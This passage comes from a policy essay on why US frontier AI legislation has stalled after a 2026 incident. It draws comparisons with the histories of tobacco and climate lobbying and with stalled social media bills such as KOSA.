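Nobody can separate the effects of these events using the available polls. The share of voters who fear losing control of AI barely changed, so the events probably made an existing fear seem more urgent.

### What lawmakers did

Congress investigated and organised after the attack, but it passed no frontier AI law in response. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it ten days after the attack ended, but they had already published a draft in early June. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then the House was in recess until November.

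Lawmakers did more after the election. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members had joined by the end of November. The caucus plans to investigate why AI systems malfunction or are compromised, and to advise Congress on how to respond. It cannot compel testimony, so it will depend on its members' contacts in industry and government. Representative Lori Trahan also planned to expand incident reporting in her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act.

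A special committee on AI would be more powerful, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had declined to rule one out. But some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Public attention gives legislators a reason to want control of AI policy, and their competition for it can slow a bill.

### Companies that ask for rules

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Three days later, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, that companies should coordinate on how fast they develop AI, and that governments should cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario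 Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*).

The appeals divided the industry, and OpenAI was itself divided, as employees' objections to its president's super PAC donations had shown.

Sceptics such as Amba Kak think companies are asking for rules that suit them, and there are good reasons to suspect this. A national rule could stop states from passing stricter laws, and large companies can afford audits more easily than new rivals can. Companies that agree to release products more slowly could also end up forming a cartel, and the antitrust protection that OpenAI lobbied for carries the same risk.

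But a rule can benefit a company and still protect the public, so checking whether a company supports rules that would hurt its business is more useful than guessing at its motives. Amodei has said the government should be able to block a model's release, which could seriously hurt Anthropic's business. OpenAI, by contrast, supported the Illinois liability shield in the spring, which would limit AI companies' liability. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act will be a good test for both companies, because it would let states go further than federal law.

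Whatever their motives, divided companies are easier to regulate. Culpepper cites British banks after the financial crisis. Once it was clear the government would impose harsh reforms, each large bank worried about its own problems and lost interest in the banks' shared concerns. AI companies may likewise be asking for rules partly because they expect to be regulated anyway.

### The White House accord

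On 29 September 2026, Trump announced that Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had agreed to safety principles. The companies promised, among other things, to work with "independent auditors" who check whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. The accord is voluntary and includes no consequences for companies that don't comply.

A company's promise to accept outside auditors could become a first step towards law. Once it has accepted them, the company will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical, and Congress could write the promise into a statute, as California did with voluntary practices in SB 53. Auditors are also a popular choice, since 48% of Navigator's respondents named independent experts among those they most trust to regulate AI, compared with 21% who named AI companies.

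So far the accord looks more like a substitute for binding rules than a step toward them. Trump opposed slowing AI down, and the accord gave him something to show voters five weeks before the midterms without a new law. The voluntary commitments of 2023 led to a binding executive order within months, but nothing binding had followed the accord by December.

The accord hasn't worked very well as a substitute, though. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll began the day after the announcement, and 57% of voters still said the administration hadn't taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, though many of them may not have heard of the accord. Trahan also planned a stricter bill despite the accord.

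### Did the industry lose once people were watching?

The politics of data centers fits Culpepper's thesis well. As opposition grew, Republicans such as Governor Greg Abbott of Texas turned against new construction. Voters then sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures, according to one count cited by the Free Press Journal.

The timing of frontier AI legislation fits Culpepper's argument less well. The industry lost the Senate vote on banning state AI laws in July 2025, and California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws later that year, when hardly anyone ranked AI as a priority. But both states weakened their bills considerably, as Culpepper would expect. The public paid more attention to AI in autumn 2026, but it is too early to tell whether Congress will do better.

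Voters may reward a politician for passing an AI safety bill, but very few will know whether its preemption clause defines "new" obligations or who licenses the auditors. Companies can still get the terms they want on such details without the public noticing, even when the bill itself is well known.

### How long people pay attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that it can be solved. As they realise what a solution would cost, they gradually lose interest, until another issue draws their attention and they think about the first only occasionally.

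AI in late 2026 seems to be in Downs's second stage, because people want action and haven't yet felt its drawbacks. The drawback they are most likely to notice is slower progress against China. Most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China does, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), but for now they seem willing to accept some delay. When people had to choose in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% preferred safe development to staying ahead of the rest of the world. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where her party needed it to.

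Downs expected attention to fade fastest for problems that hurt only a minority and stop being exciting. Job loss may not fit that description, since 71% of Americans now expect AI to reduce employment over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Noise and electricity bills also regularly remind people of the data centers near them. Frontier AI accidents are easier to forget because little reminds people of the danger between incidents. The public could therefore stay angry with AI companies for years and still lose interest in frontier safety.

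In the month after the attacks of September 2001, 46% of Americans called terrorism the country's top problem, and by August 2026 fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). Yet the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, still exists. Downs noted that institutions founded at the height of public interest usually outlast it. A federal office that licenses auditors of frontier models would probably survive too, though AI companies would find it easier to influence once the public had lost interest.

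## How long did tobacco and fossil-fuel companies hold off binding rules?

By 1950 researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress didn't put a federal agency in charge of cigarettes until 2009. Climate rules came faster but didn't last as well. The NASA scientist James Hansen warned the Senate about global warming in 1988, and the first federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars followed in 2010. The Trump administration repealed them in 2026.

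| Step | Cigarettes | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Strong public evidence of harm | 1950 | 1988 |
| First weak federal law | 1965: warnings on packs | 1992: voluntary reporting of emissions |
| First binding federal limit | 1970: ban on television and radio advertising | 2010: emission standards for new cars |
| Act of Congress to control the product or its emissions | 2009 | None for carbon dioxide |
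| Reversal | 2000: Supreme Court ended the rules of 1996 | 2026: repeal of the vehicle standards |

The length of each delay depends on the dates chosen. Federal control of cigarettes came in 2009, 59 years after the 1950 research but 45 years after the government's own finding in 1964. The climate delay is 22 years if counted from 1988, but 31 years if counted from 1979, when a National Academy of Sciences panel predicted substantial warming.

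### How cigarette companies kept the question open

In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1953 another team reported that condensed cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice.

In December 1953 the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They believed research linking smoking to cancer could destroy their industry, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which had a first-year budget of $1.2 million, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. In January 1954 the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which the companies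 declared their commitment to public health. The full-page advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and was meant to reach 43 million Americans, according to court papers quoted in *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*.

The committee only had to persuade people that scientists hadn't settled whether cigarettes were harmful, not that cigarettes were safe. Its first head, the researcher Clarence Cook Little, publicly doubted the evidence, and the industry paid for research that drew attention away from cigarettes, as the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) recounts. An unknown author wrote "Doubt is our product" in a document from the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted in *Fake News*.

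Cigarette consumption dipped slightly in 1953 and 1954 and then rose sharply, but Hill & Knowlton was only partly responsible for the rise. Most doctors paid little attention to the early studies, and millions of smokers had a reason to hope the doubters were right. Scientists also disagreed about whether comparing smokers with nonsmokers could prove that smoking caused cancer, since nobody could run the experiment on people.

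Scientists who reviewed the evidence on smoking in 1959 wrote that people would generally regard its harm as beyond dispute if tobacco were a new product, with no addicted users and no large industry skilled at persuasion.

In January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. At the time, 53% of men and about a third of women smoked regularly. Congress might have hesitated to restrict something so many voters did every day even if it had never received money from tobacco companies.

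### Warnings in exchange for preemption

After the 1964 report, the companies could no longer expect to avoid regulation altogether. The Federal Trade Commission wanted a warning that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Congress instead passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. It required a warning on packs, but not in advertisements, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*.

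In return for this mild warning, the companies got four years in which no federal regulator, state or city could require anything stronger. A New York Times editorial, quoted by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, called the act "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation". The historian Allan Brandt told Jordan Friedman of History.com that the rules were "very weak" but showed that the political system could regulate a powerful industry.

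As the four years ran out, the Senate moved to ban cigarette advertising on television. According to Mother Jones, Philip Morris president Joseph Cullman saw an advantage in the ban because new brands would struggle to establish themselves without television. The ban also hurt the companies' opponents. Since 1967, federal regulators had required stations that ran cigarette advertisements to broadcast anti-smoking messages too, and that requirement lapsed once the advertisements stopped.

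Congress passed the second act in 1969 and the president signed it in 1970. The companies accepted the advertising ban, kept any mention of cancer off the label and got a new clause preempting state rules. This time the clause had no expiry date, and neither does the one in the FRONTIER Act.

The Supreme Court later held that the clause blocked a smoker's claims only where they would impose a state requirement about smoking and health on advertising or promotion, according to *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. Smokers could still sue for fraud, so Mother Jones overstates the clause's effect when it writes that the clause essentially stopped states from awarding damages to smokers. But the warnings also helped the companies in court, since their lawyers could tell a jury that every pack had carried a warning.

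### City councils and state capitals

Federal law still let states and cities decide where people could smoke. Many cities began to restrict smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and the companies found it hard to fight so many councils at once. They had more influence in state capitals, where they sought a state-level version of the 1965 bargain by supporting bills that combined mild statewide rules with a ban on stricter local ones.

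Tobacco companies didn't always succeed in using state law to override local smoking rules. In 1994 Philip Morris and other companies backed Proposition 188 in California, which they presented as a tough statewide smoking law. It would have overridden stricter local rules, and about 70% of voters rejected it. In other states, legislatures decided whether to override local rules, with less public attention. In the early 2000s more than a dozen states still barred cities from adopting stricter smoking rules than the state's.

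State preemption laws, which stopped cities from restricting smoking, probably delayed smoke-free workplaces more than anything Congress did. They are also a clear case of organised lobbying, because few voters were asking for them.

### How lawsuits broke the deadlock

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s, but by the 1990s they had almost never won. The companies spent heavily on their defense and argued that smokers had accepted the risk.

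First, state governments began suing the companies to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, had spent on smoking-related illness. The companies' favourite argument, that smokers had chosen to smoke, worked less well against a state trying to recover medical costs.

Second, lawyers and the public saw the companies' internal documents. Researchers published the first study of these in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The documents showed that the industry had known its products caused cancer and addiction. Outsiders had known about the cancer for decades by then, so the documents added little to the medical case, but they were valuable in helping to prove deceit.

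Four states reached settlements with tobacco companies in 1997 and 1998. Florida's settlement banned outdoor cigarette advertising. Minnesota's settlement, which followed a trial and the release of thousands of internal documents, banned paid placement of cigarettes in films nationwide. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Regulatory Efforts*, by September 1998 these and other lawsuits had affected tobacco regulation more than anything the federal government had tried.

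The federal government tried twice in the 1990s to impose binding rules on tobacco companies. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules on the sale and advertising of cigarettes. The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. In 1998 the Senate spent several weeks debating a bill that grew out of a proposed national settlement. The companies strongly opposed the bill, and the Senate rejected it.

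That November, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the companies. Together with the four earlier settlements, it committed the industry to pay the states $246 billion over 25 years. The companies also had to restrict their advertising and dissolve three research and lobbying bodies, including the successor to the committee they had founded in 1953. In 2006 a federal court found that the companies had deceived the public for decades and banned them from recreating those bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

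Lawsuits could succeed where bills had failed because an attorney general can sue without a committee chair's permission or 60 votes in the Senate. A court can also order a company to hand over its files. But courts usually act after somebody has been harmed, and by 1998 cigarettes had been killing people for most of the century.

### Philip Morris supports a law

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA the authority to regulate tobacco, which the Supreme Court had ruled it lacked. Philip Morris supported the bill. Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris made Marlboro, the best-selling brand, and limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to catch up.

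Philip Morris had also tried to influence the science behind the rules. Years earlier, the FDA had commissioned the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, to study tobacco products that might be less harmful. The company approached the institute's committee and, with lawyers' advice, planned what to tell it. The tobacco companies were satisfied with the resulting report, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*.

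This is close to what Stigler would have predicted, but the law did more than benefit one company. The FDA can set standards for what cigarettes contain, although it can't ban them outright or require them to have no nicotine. States can still restrict sales and smoking more strictly than the federal government does. How much the FDA's power matters depends on who runs the agency. It proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

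Tobacco money paid for the doubt campaign, the lawyers and the lobbyists, so it must explain part of the delay. It can't explain all of it, because the companies were still rich when they started to lose. Their annual spending on advertising and promotion rose from $1.24 billion in 1980 to $5.66 billion in 1997. During the 1990s, however, they lost their credibility and could no longer count on winning in court.

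Smoking also fell long before the FDA had any power over cigarettes, from about 40% of adults in 1964 to 25% in 1995. Warnings, taxes and local smoking bans evidently did some good during the six decades without federal control of the product.

### From Hansen's testimony to a 95–0 vote

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Exxon's scientists predicted global warming with remarkable accuracy in the late 1970s and that the company chose not to disclose the predictions. They argue that such secrecy led to decades of delay. That seems too strong for the years after 1988, when independent scientists were publishing the same conclusions and Congress could read them. Hansen told a Senate committee in June 1988 that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation.

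The fossil-fuel industry's public campaign is a more likely cause of the delay in binding rules. In 1989 oil, coal, car and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which stressed the uncertainty of climate science and the cost of cutting emissions. In 1995 the coalition's own scientific advisers wrote in a draft that nobody could deny the basic science of the greenhouse effect, but the coalition kept stressing the uncertainty in its publicity.

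The first federal measures required very little of companies. A 1992 energy law set up voluntary emissions reporting, and that same year the United States joined the UN climate convention, which set no binding limits. In 1993 the House passed President Clinton's proposed energy tax, but the Senate dropped it after heavy lobbying by industry.

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators agreed on that December, exempted developing countries, and President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it.

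The Global Climate Coalition had pushed both of the resolution's arguments, but its money doesn't explain a unanimous vote well. Senators who wanted action on climate change, such as John Kerry, voted for the resolution too. Unions worried about losing jobs to countries without emissions limits, and Robert Byrd represented West Virginia, where many voters depended on coal. Climate policy also requires people to pay now for benefits that mostly arrive later and partly go to other countries, which would make it hard to win support for even without organised opposition.

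### What the climate lobby spent

Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, estimated how much organisations spent on lobbying Congress about climate change from 2000 to 2016. He searched lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy". If a tenth of a sector's reports contained these terms, he counted a tenth of its lobbying budget as spending on climate change.

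The lobbying spending totaled more than $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. More than half of it was spent from 2007 to 2010.

| Congress | Hearings on climate change | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | 7 | 80 | $58 million |
| 2005–2006 | 20 | 100 | $93 million |
| 2007–2008 | 157 | 124 | $443 million |
| 2009–2010 | 107 | 248 | $716 million |
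| 2011–2012 | 41 | 114 | $315 million |
| 2013–2014 | 53 | 234 | $229 million |

Lobbying spending rose and fell with the chance that a climate law would pass. It peaked when Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency and had promised climate legislation. In 2013 and 2014, members introduced almost as many climate bills as at the peak, but a divided government was unlikely to pass any of them, and lobbying kept falling. A simple comparison across years would therefore be misleading, because industry lobbying would appear to help climate bills pass.

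Brulle also found that fossil-fuel companies, utilities, transport companies and the big business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1. This doesn't mean opponents of climate law outspent supporters by 10 to 1, because utilities, which spent the most of any sector at $554 million, were split. Those that burned a lot of coal lobbied against climate legislation, while many with large gas plants lobbied for it because they expected to gain.

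Some of the companies' support for climate legislation may not have been sincere. Brulle cites research on companies that belonged to one coalition for climate legislation and another against it. On this reading, they preferred no law but wanted to help write one if it was coming, and they stopped lobbying for a law as soon as one no longer seemed likely.

Brulle didn't try to measure whether the lobbying worked. He points out that a climate bill passed the House in 2009 despite the 10-to-1 ratio.

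### How much did lobbying hurt the Waxman–Markey bill?

Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, both Democrats, wrote the bill that passed the House. It would have cut American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. The government would have capped total emissions and issued permits that companies could trade. The bill passed by 219 votes to 212, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*, but Senate Democrats gave up on it in the summer of 2010, a few votes short.

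The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 how much lobbying had reduced the bill's chances. They first had to identify which companies stood to gain or lose, without relying on what the companies said. To do this, they checked how each company's shares moved as the bill's perceived chances changed, which they tracked using prices in a prediction market where people bet on whether the bill would become law.

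Suppose a company is worth $20 billion, and its shares fall by 1% whenever the bill's chances rise by 10 percentage points. Going from no chance to certain passage would then cost shareholders ten times as much:

10 × 1% × $20 billion = $2 billion

Meng and Rode compared these estimated gains and losses with each company's lobbying. They then used a model in which companies lobby out of self-interest to estimate how much the lobbying had changed the bill's chances of passing. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to win, although the two groups spent similar sums, according to *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019). The expected losers included Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart, and the expected winners included General Electric.

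Overall, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Earlier research estimated that the bill's failure caused $467 billion in climate damage worldwide, so the 13-point drop amounts to about $60 billion in expected damage.

Thirteen points is a large effect, but the bill might well have failed without any lobbying. By these estimates, its chance of failure was 45% without lobbying and 58% with it, so lobbying accounts for 13 of the 58 points, or a little over a fifth.

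The other causes usually cited, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, are Senator Ted Kennedy's death, which cost Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, President Obama's decision to put health care first, and the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. The country was also coming out of a deep recession, and few politicians wanted to raise energy prices.

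The 13-point estimate is uncertain because it depends on a model of the bill's chances without lobbying, which nobody observed. The share-price evidence could also be misleading if other news, such as a change in the economic outlook, moved both share prices and the bets. Meng and Rode couldn't tell why the losers lobbied more effectively.

The result is far bigger than the 0.05 points that Kang found for the average energy provision. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because most of Kang's provisions were obscure, while companies spent over $700 million on Waxman–Markey. Money may matter most in the rare case where a major bill is close to passing and its opponents see it as a serious threat.

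Companies may also gain influence through donations. Members of Congress who receive large contributions from high-emitting companies are more likely to vote against climate policy, according to research cited in *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024). But the companies may be giving to members who already agreed with them.

In Meng and Rode's model, giving more free permits to the companies that stood to lose would also have reduced their lobbying and improved the bill's chances. The tobacco laws of 1969 and 2009 similarly each gave Philip Morris something it wanted. The drawback of such deals is that the resulting law suits the companies it regulates.

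### Limits that rested on an old law

Congress hadn't passed a climate law, so Obama relied on the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that they endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" gave the agency the legal basis to limit emissions from cars, which it did in 2010, and later from power plants.

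This approach was vulnerable because Congress had written the Clean Air Act long before it thought much about climate change, and judges could always read the act more narrowly. In 2022 the Supreme Court limited how the EPA could use the act to regulate power plants.

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits for clean energy and electric cars but set no cap on carbon dioxide. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes, using the budget procedure that avoids a filibuster. Its supporters hoped that companies and districts receiving the money would later defend the law. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to pass the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which ended many of the credits early, even though factories in many Republican districts benefited from them.

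The EPA then repealed the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, together with all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Relying partly on the 2022 ruling, it argued that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The repeal took effect in April. The United States has also withdrawn from the UN climate convention it joined in 1992, according to ECNS's *U.S. states contest Environmental Protection Agency's rollback of greenhouse gas endangerment finding* (2026).

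Health and environmental groups sued within a week, and 24 states followed in March. In June, groups sued again over the procedure the EPA had used (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of climate policy, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that the appeals court had not set a schedule for the main arguments by mid-August.

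The dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, which is far more conservative than in 2007, according to the Associated Press' *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule* (2026). A Harvard climate institute has warned that a ruling for the EPA could permanently stop future administrations from regulating greenhouse gases from transport. Future presidents would then need a new act of Congress to regulate them.

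Elections and changes on the Supreme Court were the immediate causes of these reversals. Fossil-fuel companies also spend money on elections, so they may have contributed, but the studies of lobbying in 2009 and 2010 can't show how much. The lack of a climate statute made the 2026 repeal much easier, because Trump's EPA could withdraw the vehicle standards without a vote in Congress. By contrast, the FDA has kept its authority over cigarettes through three changes of president because only Congress can take it away.

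## Why has the United States passed so little law on social media?

Congress has never passed a general law on what social media companies may do with their users' data or how they may design their apps. The two main federal rules date from 1996 and 1998, before Facebook existed. Congress has passed some narrower laws. In 2024 it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and in 2025 it required platforms to take down intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Broader bills have repeatedly stalled, often after winning large majorities in a committee or a whole chamber.

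### A shield for a small industry

In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, wasn't liable for defamatory material it carried but hadn't checked. Four years later a New York court ruled that its competitor Prodigy could be liable, because Prodigy removed offensive posts. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating.

Republican congressman Chris Cox and Democratic congressman Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to fix this. Under Section 230, an online service is not legally the publisher of what its users post, so a person defamed by a post generally has to sue whoever wrote it. A service can also remove material it considers objectionable without becoming liable, as long as it acts in good faith.

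Twenty years later the same law protected some of the richest companies in the world, whose businesses depended on hosting more posts than anyone could check. It also protected Wikipedia and thousands of small forums, so many people who dislike Facebook still fear repeal. Both parties want to change Section 230, but many Republicans think platforms remove too much and many Democrats think they remove too little. Congress has significantly narrowed the protection only once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. The Senate passed that change 97 to 2, after the industry's main trade association had dropped its opposition.

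The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 is the main early limit on social media companies. It requires them to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. But a company whose service is aimed at the general public has this duty only if it actually knows the child's age, which gives it a reason not to find out. Meta bars children under 13, but some get in with false birth dates, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

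### What happened to the bills

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified before Congress the next month. The Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019, but Congress did not pass a general privacy law.

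| Bill | Furthest point | What stopped or is holding it |
|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | House committee, 53–2 | Disputes over preemption and enforcement |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act (2022) | Senate committee, 16–6 | No floor vote |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | Senate, 91–3 | No House floor vote |
| KIDS Act (2026) | House, 267–117 | Senate sponsors reject the text |
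| Kids Online Safety Act (2026) | Senate committee, voice vote | No floor vote |

The 2022 privacy bill would have given Americans rights over their data but overridden most state privacy laws. California already had a strong law and an agency to enforce it. Nancy Pelosi, a Californian and the Speaker at the time, objected that the federal bill didn't guarantee the same protection. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak.

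The antitrust bill in the table would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over competitors' products. A companion bill would have loosened Apple's and Google's control over app stores. The companies fought hard against both bills. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, never scheduled a vote on either.

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would create a "duty of care" requiring platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, according to the law firm Brooks Pierce's *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum*. House Republican leaders said they were worried about free speech and didn't bring it to the floor.

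On 29 June 2026 the House finally passed a version of KOSA as part of the KIDS Act. Its leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and the bill got 267 of 384, 11 more than it needed. But the House had replaced the duty of care with a requirement to maintain reasonable policies against a shorter list of harms. That list omits eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression, anxiety and compulsive use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote KOSA, called the House version "dead in the Senate".

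On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass its own version by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate bill, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. The bill will expire in January if Congress doesn't pass it. Congress may first pass a smaller measure in the annual defense bill. The Senate's draft of that bill would let more victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms, according to Mollenkamp (2026), *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

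### Who or what is to blame?

KOSA has lacked leaders willing to schedule it and a text that both chambers accept. Both chambers have now passed it, but two years apart and in different forms. Paul's objection explains very little of the delay, because a bill that once had 91 supporters could probably beat a filibuster if the majority leader gave it time on the floor.

Lobbying may have affected both the antitrust bills and KOSA. The antitrust bills fit that explanation best, because they threatened the companies' core business and had support from both parties in committee. But some Democrats, including Brian Schatz, feared that the main bill would make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech. On KOSA, there is plenty of evidence that the companies had access to lawmakers. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photograph documenting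 Zuckerberg's March 2026 meeting in the office of John Thune, who sets the Senate's schedule. The meeting is not evidence that Thune changed his plans.

Concerns about speech could reasonably make a senator hesitate over KOSA even if Meta had no lobbyists. Paul thinks a duty of care would push platforms to remove lawful material to avoid being sued. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted for KOSA in committee but worries that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people, and that the American Civil Liberties Union opposes both chambers' versions. Such concerns have also led some courts to strike down limits on minors' access to platforms under the strictest constitutional test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026).

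People also disagree about how much harm social media does. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it accepted that some teenagers suffer harm. This disagreement can't be the main reason KOSA stalled, since 91 senators voted for it. It may help explain the House text, which mostly left out the harms whose causes researchers dispute.

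The companies seem to lose the visible votes but do better on the details, much as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts. But civil liberties groups also wanted the duty of care gone, so the companies weren't solely responsible for its removal.

### Juries and attorneys general

Lawyers for injured users found a way around Section 230 by suing over how the companies had designed their apps rather than over what other people had posted. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently harmed a young woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and awarded her $6 million. The companies argued that her mental health problems had nothing to do with their platforms, and promised to appeal. The Straits Times' *US jury finds Meta, YouTube liable in social media addiction trial* reports that more than a thousand similar cases are pending.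 In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

The states brought the largest case. In August, during the second week of a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. That is at most about $1.7 billion a year, or 0.8% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The changes to the apps will probably matter more than the money. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either.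 An independent auditor will have broad access to company information and be able to communicate directly with the attorneys general.

The settlement, which still needed a judge's approval in November, is in some ways stricter than KOSA, but it applies only to Meta. The states tried to address this by including terms that lower the daily limit to one hour and make Meta pay more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules.

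### Other legislatures

About 20 states have passed general privacy laws. California's came first, in 2018, after a property developer collected enough signatures to put a stricter version on the ballot and lawmakers passed their own so that he would withdraw it. Companies then took more interest in writing later laws. Reuters reported in 2021 that Virginia's privacy law, passed that year, had started as a draft from Amazon. Consumers can't sue under it, and many later state laws follow Virginia's model more closely than California's.

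The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. It issued the first fine, €120 million against Elon Musk's X, in December 2025.

Australia moved fastest, passing a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, a week after the government introduced the bill. The law took effect in December 2025, and within about a month platforms had removed or restricted roughly 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures compliance, but not whether teenagers are better off or how many opened new accounts.

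Meta and Google operate in all these places and also lobby in Brussels and Canberra, so their wealth alone can't explain why Congress did less. Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and a government with a majority in its lower house can pass a bill there without a two-thirds vote or a committee chair's cooperation.

### Who controls the evidence

The disagreement about harm exists partly because the companies limit what outsiders can study. Until the mid-2010s, researchers could download a lot of platform data. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused data, the companies restricted access, and they later cut it further. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that researchers in one Meta program waited almost two years for data and had published several papers before anyone discovered a large gap in it. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay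 $42,000 a month.

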